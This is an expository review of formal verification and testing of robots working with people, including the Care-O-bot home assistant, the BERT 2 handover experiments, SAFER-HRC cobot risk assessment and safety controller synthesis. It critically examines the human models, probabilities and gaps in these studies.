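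The last human model allows the resident to take medicine with a meal before five o'clock, and the medicine property still holds. If the resident does so, the robot still comes to believe at five or later that medicine is due, although the resident may already have had it. The earlier medicine could be a different one, but the property doesn't specify which medicine is meant. In the reminder example at the start, an unprompted tablet followed by a reminder led to a double dose. Checking a property about the dose itself would have shown whether the same thing can happen here.

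The researchers also assumed perfect sensors, so every agent in the model believes whatever is true in the house. This removes the difference between belief and fact that the formulas were written to express. In the model, the robot cannot mistake a cushion on the sofa sensor for the resident, or miss the resident getting up because the sensor failed to register it. Allowing sensor readings to differ from the truth would have been enough to make the belief operators useful.

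The modelled house has one resident and no visitors, and the doorbell never rings. The 2014 paper lists the doorbell and a second person as possible additions, and the journal article again mentions both as possible events in a real house, but none of its new models includes them. The model of overlapping activities includes only the combinations that one person showed in less than a week. Twenty-two activities have about 4.2 million possible combinations, and although most are absurd, the proof may not cover someone who eats in bed or leaves the kitchen tap running while watching television.

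### Could a richer resident have broken the properties?

Whether going from six options to 133 is a severe test depends on how the new activities affect the robot. Care-O-bot's program is deterministic in these models, so all the unpredictability comes from the resident, who can break a property only by doing something that changes the robot's behaviour.

For the medicine property this is close to impossible, because that property starts from the time on the clock, which the resident cannot change. The kitchen and sofa properties start from a command, and they fail only if something prevents the robot from carrying it out. The workframes that Webster and colleagues print for the logged activities change only the resident's own beliefs, such as "having a meal". The robot rules they print respond to the house's sensors and to the resident's answers on a tablet computer. If the other workframes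 are similar, most of the extra four million states differ only in details that the robot gets no information about.

The Brahms model was also simpler than the real robot, which gives each behaviour a priority and lets urgent behaviours interrupt some of the others. Dixon says that the model, as a first attempt, left out both features, and the robot workframes printed in the journal article all have the same priority, 10. Without interruptions, and with the doorbell silent, nothing diverts a robot on its way to the kitchen. So it's not surprising that the result was the same for four different residents, and the matching results are weaker evidence than four independent tests would be.

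### The same rules with the doorbell connected

A second study from the same group, *The fridge door is open* (2014), shows how much depended on these omissions. Dixon, Webster and colleagues translated the same 31 rules by hand for another model checker, NuSMV, and included the priorities and interruptions. They let the readings for the television, sofa, fridge door and doorbell change freely at any moment instead of modelling a person. The model had 130,593 reachable states, and each check took 6 to 13 seconds.

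In this model the group could not prove any of the properties they had proved through Brahms. Their published list includes direct counterparts of two of those properties, the kitchen command and the offer to watch television, and both were false because of how the robot's behaviours are prioritised. The doorbell behaviours have priorities of 70 and 80, the fridge alert 60, the medicine reminder 50, going to the kitchen or sofa 40, and the television offer 30. A higher-priority behaviour may prevent a trip to the kitchen from starting or cut it short. The group did prove that the robot finishes the fridge alert once it has selected it, because nothing may interrupt that behaviour.

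Dixon and colleagues published these failures before the journal article appeared, and all five of them also co-wrote the article, which does not cite their paper. The article reports that the robot always obeys a command to go to the kitchen, but does not mention that this property had failed for the same rules in a model with priorities and a working doorbell.

The failures are also hard to interpret, because the model allows behaviour that no real house would show. Dixon points out in *Towards Verification of Domestic Robot Assistants-Part 1* that the doorbell may ring at every moment forever, and the sofa sensor may report somebody sitting there when nobody is near. The group switched off counterexamples in the timed runs and published none, so it is unclear whether the kitchen command fails only under endless ringing or also under realistic conditions. If it fails only under endless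 ringing, the remedy is to assume that the doorbell eventually stops and check again.

The published rules suggest that the sofa command, at least, can fail. Suppose the resident leaves the fridge open, sits down and sends the robot to the sofa. Before the robot arrives, the door has been open for more than thirty seconds. The fridge alert has higher priority and the trip to the sofa is interruptible, so the robot breaks off, goes to its standard position in the living room and announces that the fridge door is open. The alert then sets several of the robot's goals to false, including going to the sofa, and the robot offers to go to the kitchen or wait where it is. Unless a later event brings the robot to the sofa, the property fails. The designers may have wanted this, since an open fridge can make an earlier command obsolete, but then the sofa property is the wrong requirement.

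The model would show this failure if it gave the resident one extra option, leaving the fridge open, and also included the robot's priorities and interruptions. It would not need a visitor or a broken sensor. Adding an option like this tests the robot more thoroughly than adding many combinations of eating, washing and sleeping that none of its rules respond to.

The same priorities affect the medicine reminder, which is interruptible and ranks below both the doorbell and the fridge alert. A visitor who rings at five o'clock could therefore interrupt it. The robot might return to the reminder afterwards if its conditions still hold, but neither study checked a property that requires the robot to deliver it.

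Dixon says in the talk that the group found one small bug in the robot's behaviours, a wrongly set flag, by reading the rules and not with the model checker. They also learned late, from talking to the Hertfordshire developers, that behaviours of equal priority can interrupt each other, which their model did not allow. Much of the benefit seems to have come from working out exactly what the robot does. Dixon also says that most of the properties in the NuSMV study concerned how the rules work internally, and that requirements on the robot would have been better.

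### When the rules change

The Hertfordshire team kept adding and removing rules, and each change made the hand-written model out of date. Paul Gainer, then an undergraduate at Liverpool, wrote a program called CRutoN to translate the rules into NuSMV input automatically. *Verification for a Robotic Assistant* (Gainer) explains that this was difficult because the rules had no fixed syntax or formal specification. Gainer had to analyse them one by one and ask the Hertfordshire team what some of them meant. CRutoN first converts the rules into an intermediate form and then into a model. The user can describe new kinds of rule, choose how finely the model represents time, and settle ambiguities when prompted. *CRutoN* (Gainer, Dixon and colleagues, 2017) presented the tool at a conference on formal methods.

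CRutoN removes the tedious part of the work and the intermediate Brahms step. But it translates only the robot's rules, which don't describe the resident, so somebody still has to decide how the sensors may change and which of those changes a person could cause. Dixon suggests starting modestly, by tracking which room the person is in and letting the sofa sensor respond only when the person is near the sofa. That would remove many impossible runs without a theory of what people want.

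Brahms has been used for longer in space research. According to Dixon, researchers at NASA and Middlesex University used the Liverpool group's formal definition in their own tool, which can pass a Brahms model to several model checkers. One of these, PRISM, calculates probabilities, so belief-certainties need not be lost. In *Formal verification of astronaut-rover teams for planetary surface operations*, Webster, Dennis and colleagues (2020) used BrahmsToPromela and SPIN again, for a rover that has to decide which of several competing activities, including helping an astronaut, matters most. Their human model represents the astronaut's predicted behaviour on an excursion. Astronauts usually follow a plan, so this prediction is probably better founded than any list of what a resident might do at home.

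Residents of the Robot House can also add their own behaviours to the robot through an interface called Teach-me. These behaviours all have priority zero. In Dixon's example, a resident asks for two reminders at two o'clock, one for a favourite television programme and one to take medicine. The robot can run only one behaviour at a time, so the medicine reminder might never run. The Hertfordshire team wanted to warn users about such conflicts as they typed, and in 2015 the two groups were still discussing which conflicts to report and how to explain them to residents.

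## What happened when a proof was compared with real people?

The parallel study in Bristol compared its results with real people, which the Care-O-bot work had not done. Researchers from Liverpool and Bristol calculated how often a robot would succeed in handing a table leg to a person, simulated the same task, and then tried it with ten volunteers. The first calculation gave a success rate above 99.999%, but the robot succeeded in only 88 of 100 attempts with the volunteers. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) describes how the researchers traced the difference and changed the model until it also gave 88.0%.

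The robot, BERT 2, is a humanoid torso with two arms that helps a person assemble a table. The person starts a handover with a spoken signal. BERT 2 picks up a table leg, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person replies, looks at the leg and pulls on it gently. The robot then checks whether the person's head is turned towards the leg (gaze), whether a pull has shifted the robot's fingers (pressure), and whether the person's hand is on the leg (location). If all three are true, it opens its hand. Otherwise it ends the handover and keeps the leg. In the experiments, an operator relayed the spoken signals by pressing a key, so speech recognition could not cause a failure.

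The team set two targets. At least 95% of handovers should succeed in a factory, and at least 60% in a research laboratory.

Webster and colleagues use three methods because each has a different weakness. The formal model omits most of the physics. A simulator can run the robot's real control software with simulated arms, weights and friction, but it only samples the possible runs. Experiments use real people and a real robot, but they are slow and expensive. When two methods give conflicting results, the researchers look for a mistake in one of the models, the written requirement or the tools.

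### A person who always does the right thing

The formal model is about 300 lines of code for PRISM, the probabilistic model checker. Four modules describe the person, four describe the robot and its sensors, and one keeps time. The human model is a short script with a single branch. The person activates the robot, waits, says they are ready, and then either stays on the task or loses interest. The researchers set the probability of losing interest to zero and fixed the person's gaze, pressure and location as always correct.

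This person is even more predictable than the Care-O-bot resident, who had six options an hour. The team chose this deliberately, to measure the robot's reliability in a "typical use case", in which the person knows the robot and wants the handover to work. All the uncertainty in the model therefore came from the sensors. The team had no measurements of the sensors' accuracy, so they assumed that each sensor was right 95% of the time.

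### From 99.999% to 88.0%

In the first model, the robot keeps reading its sensors until all three conditions hold or 100 seconds have passed. Each round of readings succeeds with probability 0.95³, or 85.7%. The chance that five rounds all fail is only about 6 in 100,000, and the robot has time for many more than five. The calculated success rate was therefore almost 100%, and the robot appeared to meet the factory target easily.

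In the simulator, 80 of 100 runs succeeded. The simulated robot often dropped the leg, a failure nobody had thought to include in the PRISM model. But the simulator exaggerated the problem, partly because it used placeholder values for properties such as the leg's material. When the team had the real robot pick up and carry the leg 100 times with no person involved, it dropped the leg three times.

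The volunteers had 12 failed handovers: two dropped legs, seven pressure errors and three location errors. Video and sensor records linked the pressure errors to volunteers who had pulled more gently than usual. The location errors occurred when the motion-tracking system briefly lost the leg. The difference between 80 and 88 successes in 100 could be due to chance, but the simulator was wrong about almost every cause of failure, so an overall success rate is a weak test of a model.

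The team next put the measured error rates into PRISM, but the result barely changed until they altered the model so that each sensor gives one reading per handover.

| Version of the PRISM model | Calculated success rate |
|---|---|
| Assumed sensor errors, repeated readings | 99.9995% |
| Measured sensor errors, repeated readings | 99.9995% |
| Measured sensor errors, one reading per handover | 90.0% |
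| The same, with dropped legs | 88.2% |
| The same, with a software fault | 88.0% |

With one reading per handover, the calculation reduces to a multiplication. Two of the 100 handovers failed because the robot dropped the leg, which left 98 in which a sensor could make a mistake:

- Pressure and location both read correctly: (1 − 7/98) × (1 − 3/98) = 0.900
- The robot also keeps hold of the leg: 0.900 × 0.98 = 0.882
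- The software also works: 0.882 × 0.998 = 0.880

Whether the model allowed repeated readings mattered far more than whether it used guessed or measured sensor rates. If the team had kept their guess of 95% for each sensor and allowed only one reading, the model would have given 85.7%, about two points below the volunteers' result. With measured rates and repeated readings, its result was 12 points too high. The model treated repeated readings as independent, but a person who pulls gently once will probably pull gently again a moment later, much as a sleeping resident misses every reminder.

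Webster and colleagues explain that the correction matched the rates to the model. They had counted the share of handovers in which a sensor failed, not the share of readings. A simpler problem was that the robot's program did not keep trying. According to *Coverage-Driven Verification* (Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, 2015), the robot waits for one complete set of readings, decides once, and stops without releasing if any condition fails. All four people who wrote that paper also worked on the comparison with volunteers. Checking the PRISM model against the program could have found the mistake before the experiments began.

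The software fault appeared only in the simulator. After the experiments, the team adjusted the simulator and ran it 500 times. In one run, the robot's control program crashed because it could not connect to the part that plans arm movements. This did not happen in any of the 100 handovers with volunteers, but if the real robot had the same fault at the same rate, there would be an 82% chance of not seeing it in 100 handovers. The researchers could not tell whether the fault ever happens outside the simulator, so they included it in the formal model as a precaution.

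### Was the 88.0% a prediction?

The final results agreed closely, with 88.0% from the proof, 87.8% from the simulator and 88.0% from the experiments. Webster and colleagues report the average as 87.9% ± 0.1%. They acknowledge that the experiments alone would have given a similar figure, but argue that agreement among the three methods justifies more confidence in it.

The agreement on the success rate is very little evidence for the model, because the team put the failure rates from the experiments into the model and got the experiments' success rate back. This is calibration, or adjusting a model to fit known data. Testing a prediction would require data that weren't used in the adjustment. The simulator's result isn't independent of the experiments either. The researchers made the simulator lose track of the leg in 3.1% of readings, the rate they had observed, and lowered the minimum pulling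 force from 5 newtons to 1 by trial and error until pressure errors were about as common as in the experiments.

The match to one decimal place is partly luck. In the experiments, every failure had one cause, so the successes were 100 − 2 − 7 − 3 = 88. The multiplication allows a pressure error and a location error to occur in the same handover, which slightly reduces the number of failed handovers and raises the result to 88.2%. The software fault, which no volunteer encountered, then lowers it to 88.0%.

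The ± 0.1% describes how close the three results are to one another. It does not describe the uncertainty about the robot's true success rate, which is much larger. Webster and colleagues name a suitable way to calculate that uncertainty, the modified Wald method, as a topic for future work. A common version adds two successes and two failures to the data before calculating a 95% interval:

p = (88 + 2) / (100 + 4) = 0.865

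p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 104) = 0.865 ± 0.066

The true rate is therefore plausibly anywhere from 80% to 93%. That is comfortably above the laboratory target and below the factory target.

However, this interval treats the 100 attempts as independent, although each volunteer made ten of them. Two volunteers had seven of the 12 failures, while four had none. The researchers found no significant effect of practice or robotics experience, but they could easily have missed one in such a small group, and they report no test for differences between individuals. If each volunteer counts as one observation, the interval widens to roughly 78% to 98%. The factory target then falls inside it, so the finding that the robot misses this target is less certain than it seems.

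The published results allow a rough test of prediction. Calibrated on only the first five volunteers, the final model would have predicted a success rate of 86.0%. The other five succeeded in 45 of 50 attempts, or 90%. An error of four points is not large for so few people, but it is a more realistic measure of the model's accuracy than a tenth of a point.

A more useful test would be to predict the effect of a change to the robot, then check the prediction. Suppose BERT 2 took a second set of readings whenever the first set failed. If the two sets were independent, the success rate would rise to 96.8%, which is enough for the factory. If the second set corrected only the location errors, because people who pull gently keep doing so, the rate would rise to just 90.7%. A few hundred more handovers could show which figure is closer to the real rate. Webster and colleagues recommend more robust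 sensing, but they report no test of a redesigned robot.

### The missing trials with an unready person

The success rate is a poor measure of safety, because a robot could score well by letting go of the leg every time, whether or not anyone was holding it. The relevant safety requirement is that the robot must not hand over the leg if the person is not ready, and PRISM calculated a probability of 1 that this requirement would be met.

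That result shows very little, because the modelled person always looks, pulls and places their hand correctly, so the robot never has an unready person to misjudge. The researchers had also set the rate of false positives, in which a sensor reports an unready person as ready, to zero for all three sensors. They did so because the experiments had produced none, but the volunteers had been ready in all 100 attempts, so the sensors had no opportunity to make this mistake and the data are compatible with any false positive rate. By comparison, the gaze sensor had 98 opportunities to miss a volunteer's correct gaze and never did, which suggests that its rate of that error is below about 3%.

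The gaze sensor's error rate could matter a good deal. The team originally guessed that the sensor would wrongly report 5% of people who are looking away as looking at the leg. At that rate, someone who is holding the leg correctly but looking away would receive it about 4.5% of the time.

The simulator may not offer better evidence, even though this requirement passed in all 53 of the runs that tested it. The simulated person cooperated in every run. As Webster and colleagues point out, the automatic check treated the person as ready only if the sensors indicated it. The 53 passes equal the 32 pressure errors plus the 21 location errors in those runs, so they appear to be cases in which a ready person did not get the leg.

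The volunteers were also an unusually favourable group. Eight of the ten were roboticists: three postgraduate students, four postdoctoral researchers and an entrepreneur. Everyone received clear instructions and practised until they completed three handovers in a row. Seven needed more than three practice runs, which the 88% success rate excludes. The two people without robotics experience succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts, against 72 of 80 for the rest, but both dropped legs happened to occur in their attempts. Excluding those, the two groups did about equally well. Results from two newly trained people can't show how an untrained or distracted worker would behave.

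The experiments and the simulator revealed more about physical hazards than the proof did, because the PRISM model contained no speeds or distances. One requirement was for the robot to start at restricted speed. The paper's text reports 78 violations in 98 trials, but its table lists 78 passes and 20 failures. The table is probably right, because it also gives a pass rate of 0.8 and the text calls the violations occasional. The simulator recorded 63 failures in 500 runs. Another requirement limited the speed of the robot's hand within 10 centimetres of the person. The team could check this in 90 of the trials with volunteers and found no violation. In the 500 simulated runs, the hand never came that close to the person, a gap in the simulator that the matching success rates had hidden.

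### Simulated people who do not cooperate

The Bristol group had already developed a way to test BERT 2's software with simulated people, who can behave carelessly without anyone getting hurt. The method, called coverage-driven verification, comes from microchip design, where engineers also face far more possible situations than they can test. One program generates tests, a second runs them in the simulator, a third checks whether the software meets its requirements, and a fourth records coverage, meaning which parts of the code and which requirements the tests have reached. The engineers then add tests for whatever has not been reached.

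In this simulator the person is a floating head and hand, and each test is a script for what the person does. A generator first chooses the order of the actions, such as activating the robot, waiting and looking at the leg, then fills in details such as the length of the wait and the angle of the head. The simplest generator picks the actions at random. Araiza-Illan and colleagues ran 100 random tests and 100 more in which the person always activated the robot correctly at the start. None of the 200 reached the part of the program that releases the leg, because a person acting at random hardly ever completes the whole procedure.

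To reach the point where the robot releases the leg, the group used the model checker UPPAAL to write the script. They had it generate a run of a formal model that includes the release, then deleted the robot's steps and used the rest as instructions for the simulated person. Four tests made this way were enough to exercise all five requirements. The formal model doesn't have to describe people accurately here, because it is used only to generate situations in which to test the real program. A mistake in the model can't produce a false proof, though it may waste a test or miss a situation.

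Random tests remain useful for situations the engineers did not think of. In *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots*, Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2015) listed 20 combinations of human and robot behaviour that a correct program could reach. A hundred random tests covered seven of them, and 340 tests derived from the model covered 18. The model-based tests missed the combination in which the person never activates the robot and the one in which the person gives the first signal but not the second. The robot exceeded its speed limit of 250 millimetres per second in every test, and in one model-based test it hit the simulated person while moving faster than that.

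The group then tried to make the simulated person more purposeful by using belief-desire-intention agents, which are programs that select plans according to their goals and current beliefs. For the table task, the engineers could give the agents any combination of 38 beliefs, for example that the person wants three legs or has become bored. There are about 275 billion combinations, most of them useless as tests. In *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions*, Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016) used reinforcement learning, which improves choices by trial and reward, to find combinations that activate as many of the agents' plans as possible. The search took about three hours and produced tests that covered as much code as manually chosen ones. Both sets of tests revealed the robot closing its hand too near the person's hand, but only a manually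 chosen test revealed it releasing a leg too slowly.

*Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016) compared three kinds of simulated person, with 160 tests of the table task for each. It concludes that the agents were the most effective at finding violations, because only the agent-based tests broke the requirement not to release a leg to an unready person. But there were just two such failures, which the paper attributes to the robot deciding too late. Random behaviour was much better at exposing the hazard of the closing hand. It led to a violation in 31 of the 64 tests that checked this requirement, compared with 4 of 83 for the agents and 2 of 130 for scripts from the model checker. Purposeful behaviour gets a test deep into the task, but a simulated person who ignores the procedure is probably more likely to have a hand in the wrong place.

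The comparison with volunteers did not use this variety, since all 500 of its final simulated runs followed the cooperative script. Combining the two could have tested the robot with imperfect sensors and an unready person, but someone would still have had to measure how often the real sensors give false positives.

### A later comparison with a service robot

*Specification, stochastic modeling and analysis of interactive service robotic applications* (Lestingi, Zerla and colleagues, 2023) compares a formal model with a real mobile robot on tasks drawn from healthcare, such as leading a patient to a waiting room. The modelled people can make unexpected choices and get tired at different rates. Statistical model checking estimates the probability that the robot completes its mission. The researchers then run benchmark missions on the real robot and calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval, another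 standard way to express the uncertainty in an observed success rate. For 88 successes in 100 missions, the interval would be 80.0% to 93.6%. Comparing the model's estimate with such an interval shows how much of a disagreement could be due to chance, a comparison the BERT 2 study did not make.

Where necessary, the researchers replaced the people in these missions with virtual humans controlled by a real operator. The operator can make unpredictable choices but does not get tired when the virtual patient walks, so these runs test the model of the robot better than the model of fatigue, for which data are scarce.

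## How are workers' mistakes included in the safety analysis of industrial robots?

The Bristol volunteers knew the robot and wanted the handover to succeed. An engineer who installs a cobot in a factory also has to consider workers who reach in too early, stand in the wrong place or repeat a step, and usually does this by hand in a risk assessment. A group at the Politecnico di Milano and the National Research Council of Italy automated much of that assessment and added error phenotypes to it. Researchers in York and Sheffield used error probabilities to design the robot's protection.

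### The ordinary risk assessment

ISO 12100, the general international standard for machine safety, sets out the procedure for assessing and reducing risk. As Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues explain in *SAFER-HRC* (2016), the engineer writes down what the machine is for, lists the hazards, estimates the risk of each, decides which risks are too high and adds protection. Because a new sensor or barrier can create hazards or change how people behave, the engineer repeats these steps until no new risk appears and the remaining ones are acceptable. In Europe, this process leads up to the CE mark.

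The technical report ISO/TR 14121-2 offers a way to score the risks. It adds up three numbers for likelihood:

Cl = Fr + Pr + Av

Fr is how often the worker is exposed, Pr is how probable the dangerous event is, and Av is how hard it is to avoid harm. A matrix combines the sum of these three scores with the severity of the injury. *Safety Assessment of Collaborative Robotics through Automated Formal Verification* (Vicentini, Askarpour and colleagues, 2018) starts with 5 for exposure, at least 2 for probability and 5 for avoidance, because a person beside a cobot is always exposed and, without training or warnings, has little chance to get out of the way. A sum of 12 with the default severity of 3 is already too high, so almost every possible contact needs some protection.

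ISO 10218 deals with industrial robots in particular. Part 1 covers the robot and part 2 the complete cell. ISO/TS 15066 adds detail for cobots, including limits for eleven regions of the body according to how much pressure each tolerates. Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, summarise its four safety modes:

- Monitored stop: the robot stays powered but does not move while a person is in the shared space.
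- Hand guiding: the robot moves only when a person pushes it.
- Speed and separation monitoring: the robot slows down as a person approaches.
- Power and force limiting: contact may happen, but too weakly to injure anyone.

Both parts of ISO 10218 appeared in new editions in 2025. According to The Robot Report, part 1 now includes requirements for collaborative applications that used to be in ISO/TS 15066.

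Safety analyses include workers' mistakes as reasonably foreseeable misuse, which ISO 12100 defines as use that the designer did not intend but that readily predictable human behaviour can bring about. ISO (2025) describes part 2 of ISO 10218 as covering intended use and specified misuse that is "reasonably foreseeable by the integrator", the company that puts the cell together. ANSI, the American standards institute, describes part 1 in nearly the same words, with the manufacturer in place of the integrator. Which mistakes count as foreseeable therefore depends a good deal on who does the analysis, and the team will not add protection against those it fails to think of.

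### From a task description to a search

SAFER-HRC ("Safety Analysis through Formal vERification in Human-Robot Collaboration") turns the description of a robot cell into logical formulas and searches them for hazardous runs. The method first splits the task into small actions, each with conditions that must hold before, during and after it. In the 2016 example, a worker puts a part on a pallet and holds it while a robot drives in screws. The robot may start on a screw only when the worker has prepared a fixture. While the robot works, the worker may have only their hands on the pallet.

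The second step is to divide the workspace into regions. Every part of the robot and of the worker's body is in exactly one region at a time. Neighbouring body parts must be in the same region or adjacent ones, so that the tool doesn't check impossible positions, such as a worker's head in one corner of the workspace and hands in another. Each region also has labels that describe it, such as whether it contains an obstacle that could trap a hand.

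The formulas are in TRIO, a temporal logic that measures time in units. It has one basic operator: Dist(φ, d) is true now if φ is true d time units from now. Vicentini and colleagues give this example:

Alw (leave_home ⇒ Dist(at_target, 3))

It means that whenever the robot leaves its home position, it is at its target three time units later. The same language defines the hazards. A trapping hazard occurs when a moving part of the robot enters a cramped region that already contains part of the worker's body. In an open region, where the person can recoil, the hazard is a sudden contact instead. If the hand reaches the cramped region after the robot, then under the formulas, this does not count as trapping.

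In the last step, a tool called Zot searches for a run that fits the description of the cell but violates the safety property. This property requires that whenever a risk exceeds the threshold, some protective measure is active and the risk is back below the threshold one time unit later. If Zot finds a counterexample, the engineer adds a measure and runs the search again. If it finds none, the property holds for all runs up to the chosen length.

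Askarpour and colleagues report two problems in the screwdriving cell, which has nine regions. The worker could lean in to watch the screw go in and get hit in the face when the robot moved back. The worker could also let go of the part too early. They changed the conditions so that the robot pauses if anything other than a hand comes near the pallet, and works only while the worker is holding the part. Each search took a few seconds. The model had no list of errors at this stage, and both mistakes appeared because no rule excluded them.

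### Errors as formulas

The group's papers of 2017 and 2019 added the phenotypes. The worker in the model has two decisions for each action, when to start and when to stop, and the time-related errors are formulas about those decisions. Once an action is ready, the worker has a set time, Δ, in which to start it. Askarpour and colleagues then define the errors roughly as follows:

- Early start: the worker starts while the preconditions are still false.
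- Delay: the worker starts after the action has been ready for longer than Δ.
- Omission: the action has been ready for at least Δ and the worker never starts it.
- Repetition: the worker starts a finished action again, or carries on after reaching its goal.

In this model, a worker's position is an error when an action requires the worker to be in a certain place, such as behind a line, and the worker is not there during the action. Poor performance is represented only by a yes-or-no value that the tool can set freely, so the model does not distinguish a loose screw from a crooked fixture.

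The tool can combine these errors in any way, up to a limit on their number. In the reported experiments, a run contains at most four errors in a task of about twenty actions. The researchers consider this reasonable for an average operator but cite no data for it. If, for example, each of twenty actions independently went wrong 5% of the time, about one run in 390 would have more than four errors. At 10%, it would be about one in 23. A factory may repeat a task hundreds of times a day, so the excluded runs would not be rare. The model can also tie the limit to the worker's expertise, attention and vigour. A worker who rates high on all three then makes no errors, which seems to overestimate experts.

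### A mobile robot and two workers

The largest published case is a cell where workers and a robot prepare metal parts for machining. A robot arm on a mobile base travels along an aisle between assembly and inspection stations. Two workers may swap places or take over each other's jobs or the robot's. Vicentini and colleagues divided the floor into regions and each region into lower, middle and upper layers, which gave 69 locations. They modelled each worker's head, chest, arm, fingers and leg.

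The first round of the search found 27 different hazards in 60 instances. Sudden contacts made up 73% of them. Trapping hazards are easier for a human assessor to spot because they occur at fixed places, such as a pallet wall, while a moving arm can hit someone anywhere along its path. In one run, a worker bends down for an inspection at the wrong moment, and the robot may strike the worker's head. In another, the worker confuses two jobs and starts picking pieces from the robot's bin.

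Unintended behaviour accounted for 45% of the hazards. More than half would therefore exist even if nobody made a mistake.

The 2019 paper, which analyses almost the same cell, describes a run in which a worker stops the robot to inspect a pallet but signals it to resume while still walking there. The worker makes this mistake at time 3. The robot arm starts to move, and at time 8 it may hit the worker's head or arms. The counterexample includes both the mistake and the collision, whereas a checklist that records only the collision would miss the cause. The changes limited the robot's speed and force and, for hazards to the head, kept the arm out of the upper layer.

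Each round of the 69-location analysis took 19 minutes and 37 seconds on average, on an ordinary desktop computer. The searches in the 2019 paper took between 5 minutes 20 seconds and 8 minutes. Building the model takes several days, though an engineer can reuse much of it. Vicentini and colleagues say the whole process still takes less effort than a thorough manual assessment, but they base this on the experience of some members of their team.

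Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues (2019) set a clearer test in *Formal Verification-based Risk Assessment for Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration*. The method passes if it finds at least every hazard that human experts find, with comparable risk values and similar protective measures. This is a sensible minimum, but the experts and the method can still miss the same hazard. Revealing it would take records of accidents and near misses from a working cell.

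### What the search leaves unchecked

Zot examines runs only up to a fixed length, so it cannot find hazards that first arise later. In the 2019 cases the limits were 40 and 60 time units, enough for several repetitions of the task. In an invented example, a worker leaves one screw slightly loose in every cycle and the pallet shifts after the tenth. A search that covers three cycles would miss this hazard. For some models, runs beyond a certain length add nothing new. The 2016 paper states that its limit of 100 was above that length, but the 2019 paper makes no such claim for its limits.

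Askarpour, Rossi and Tiryakiler (2020), in *Co-Simulation of Human-Robot Collaboration*, used a 3D simulator to replay Zot's runs of a robot handing a part to a person. At some of the moments Zot had reported as hazardous, the arm and the gripper were in the same region but looked safely apart. The researchers suspect that the regions were too coarse. Smaller regions would reduce these false alarms but slow the search.

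A more serious possibility is that the model could miss contacts. It counts two parts as touching only if they are in the same region, so a hand and a gripper on opposite sides of a boundary are only "adjacent", however close they are. Vicentini and colleagues acknowledge that placing each robot part in a single region is valid only if the regions are small enough. They argue that their regions are small enough because the regions follow the robot's programmed movements.

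Vicentini and colleagues also assume that the protective measures work perfectly. In their model, "force limiting is active" implies that the pressure on the worker's body is low. A successful search therefore establishes that every hazard it found has a suitable measure assigned to it. Whether the force limiter works is left to separate reliability standards. This is normal in engineering, but it means that the proof covers careless workers and not faulty sensors in the protective measures.

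*Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (2021) names SAFER-HRC as the main formal method for industrial cobots, but proposes searching for dangerous worker behaviour in a simulator instead. *Formal Verification of Safety Properties of Collaborative Robotic Applications including Variability* (Rathmair, Luckeneder and colleagues, 2021) still uses model checking, and applies it to cobots whose design or behaviour may vary.

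### Letting the computer choose the protection

In SAFER-HRC, a person picks the protective measures, whereas Gleirscher and Calinescu use controller synthesis, a method in which a computer searches for them. A safety controller is the software that controls when the robot slows down, stops or carries on. They study a cell at an unnamed British company, where a worker and a robot arm exchange parts across a workbench and the arm takes the parts to a spot welder. A range finder and a light barrier already stop the machines when someone comes too close.

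An engineer describes each critical event, such as a worker standing near the active welder, along with the possible responses and how much lost production and annoyance each would cause. A program called YAP turns this description into a Markov decision process. The model checker PRISM then searches for a policy, which is a rule that specifies the action to take in each state. If a worker is near the welder, the controller might switch everything off, tell the worker to leave, and then resume the job.

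Human and technical failures have probabilities in this model:

- The worker enters the cell while knowing that the machines are running: 10%.
- The range finder fails to notice: 5%.
- A hazard that the controller misses or handles too late leads to a mishap: 20%.

If the controller always reacts in time to what the range finder detects, these probabilities multiply to 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001, or one mishap in a thousand opportunities. With 200 opportunities a day (an invented figure), there would be a mishap every five days on average. No company could run a cell with that many mishaps, so the numbers should be read as placeholders. Gleirscher and Calinescu say they could not collect industrial data and had to make "best guesses".

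They tested seven versions of the model, from one critical event and 322 states to seven events and 21,670 states. PRISM finished every search within 54 seconds. They scored each controller by its chance of returning to a safe state without a mishap. In the largest model, the controller chosen for low nuisance and effort scored 100% from every starting point. The one chosen for productivity averaged 72%, and from its worst starting point a mishap was certain. If an engineer gives the search the wrong objective, the resulting controller can be optimal for that objective and still be dangerous.

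The 100% score is less impressive than it looks because it covers only states in which the sensors have already detected a critical event, so an intrusion that the range finder misses does not lower it. The search also makes the worker's remaining free choices together with the controller's, to meet the same objective, so the worker is closer to a partner than to the opponent assumed in a worst-case check. Gleirscher and Calinescu defend this by arguing that workplace safety rules assume trained operators who make honest errors and do not act maliciously. They accept that the guarantee holds only for the choices made for the worker, and propose to treat the problem as a game in later work.

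Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues (2022), in *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration*, turned a controller into executable code and ran randomised tests on it. They used a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the cell, because Covid-19 restrictions kept them away from the real one. The code resumed the job by itself after dealing with a hazard, which the company's emergency stops did not do. The tests are better evidence about the software than about the 10% and 20% figures, because the programmer decides how often a simulated worker enters the cell. Stefanakos, Calinescu and colleagues, in *Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot*, applied the approach to a mobile robot in a prototype manufacturing cell.

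### People in a strawberry tunnel

Farms have fewer fences than factories, and the people who wander in may have no training. The robot in *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* drives along rows of strawberries at night and shines ultraviolet light on them to control mildew. The light can injure people's eyes. An earlier hazard analysis found that the risk is highest when the robot changes rows and somebody approaches from the side.

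The model divides the surroundings into a green zone more than seven metres from the robot, a yellow zone from three to seven metres and a red zone within three. Anyone in the red zone during a row change counts as injured. The human model is a set of probabilities of moving closer, which depend on the person's awareness. An aware person in the yellow zone enters the red zone with probability 0.3, and a less aware one with probability 0.5. A "deliberate" person, for instance someone curious who does not know the danger, always enters it.

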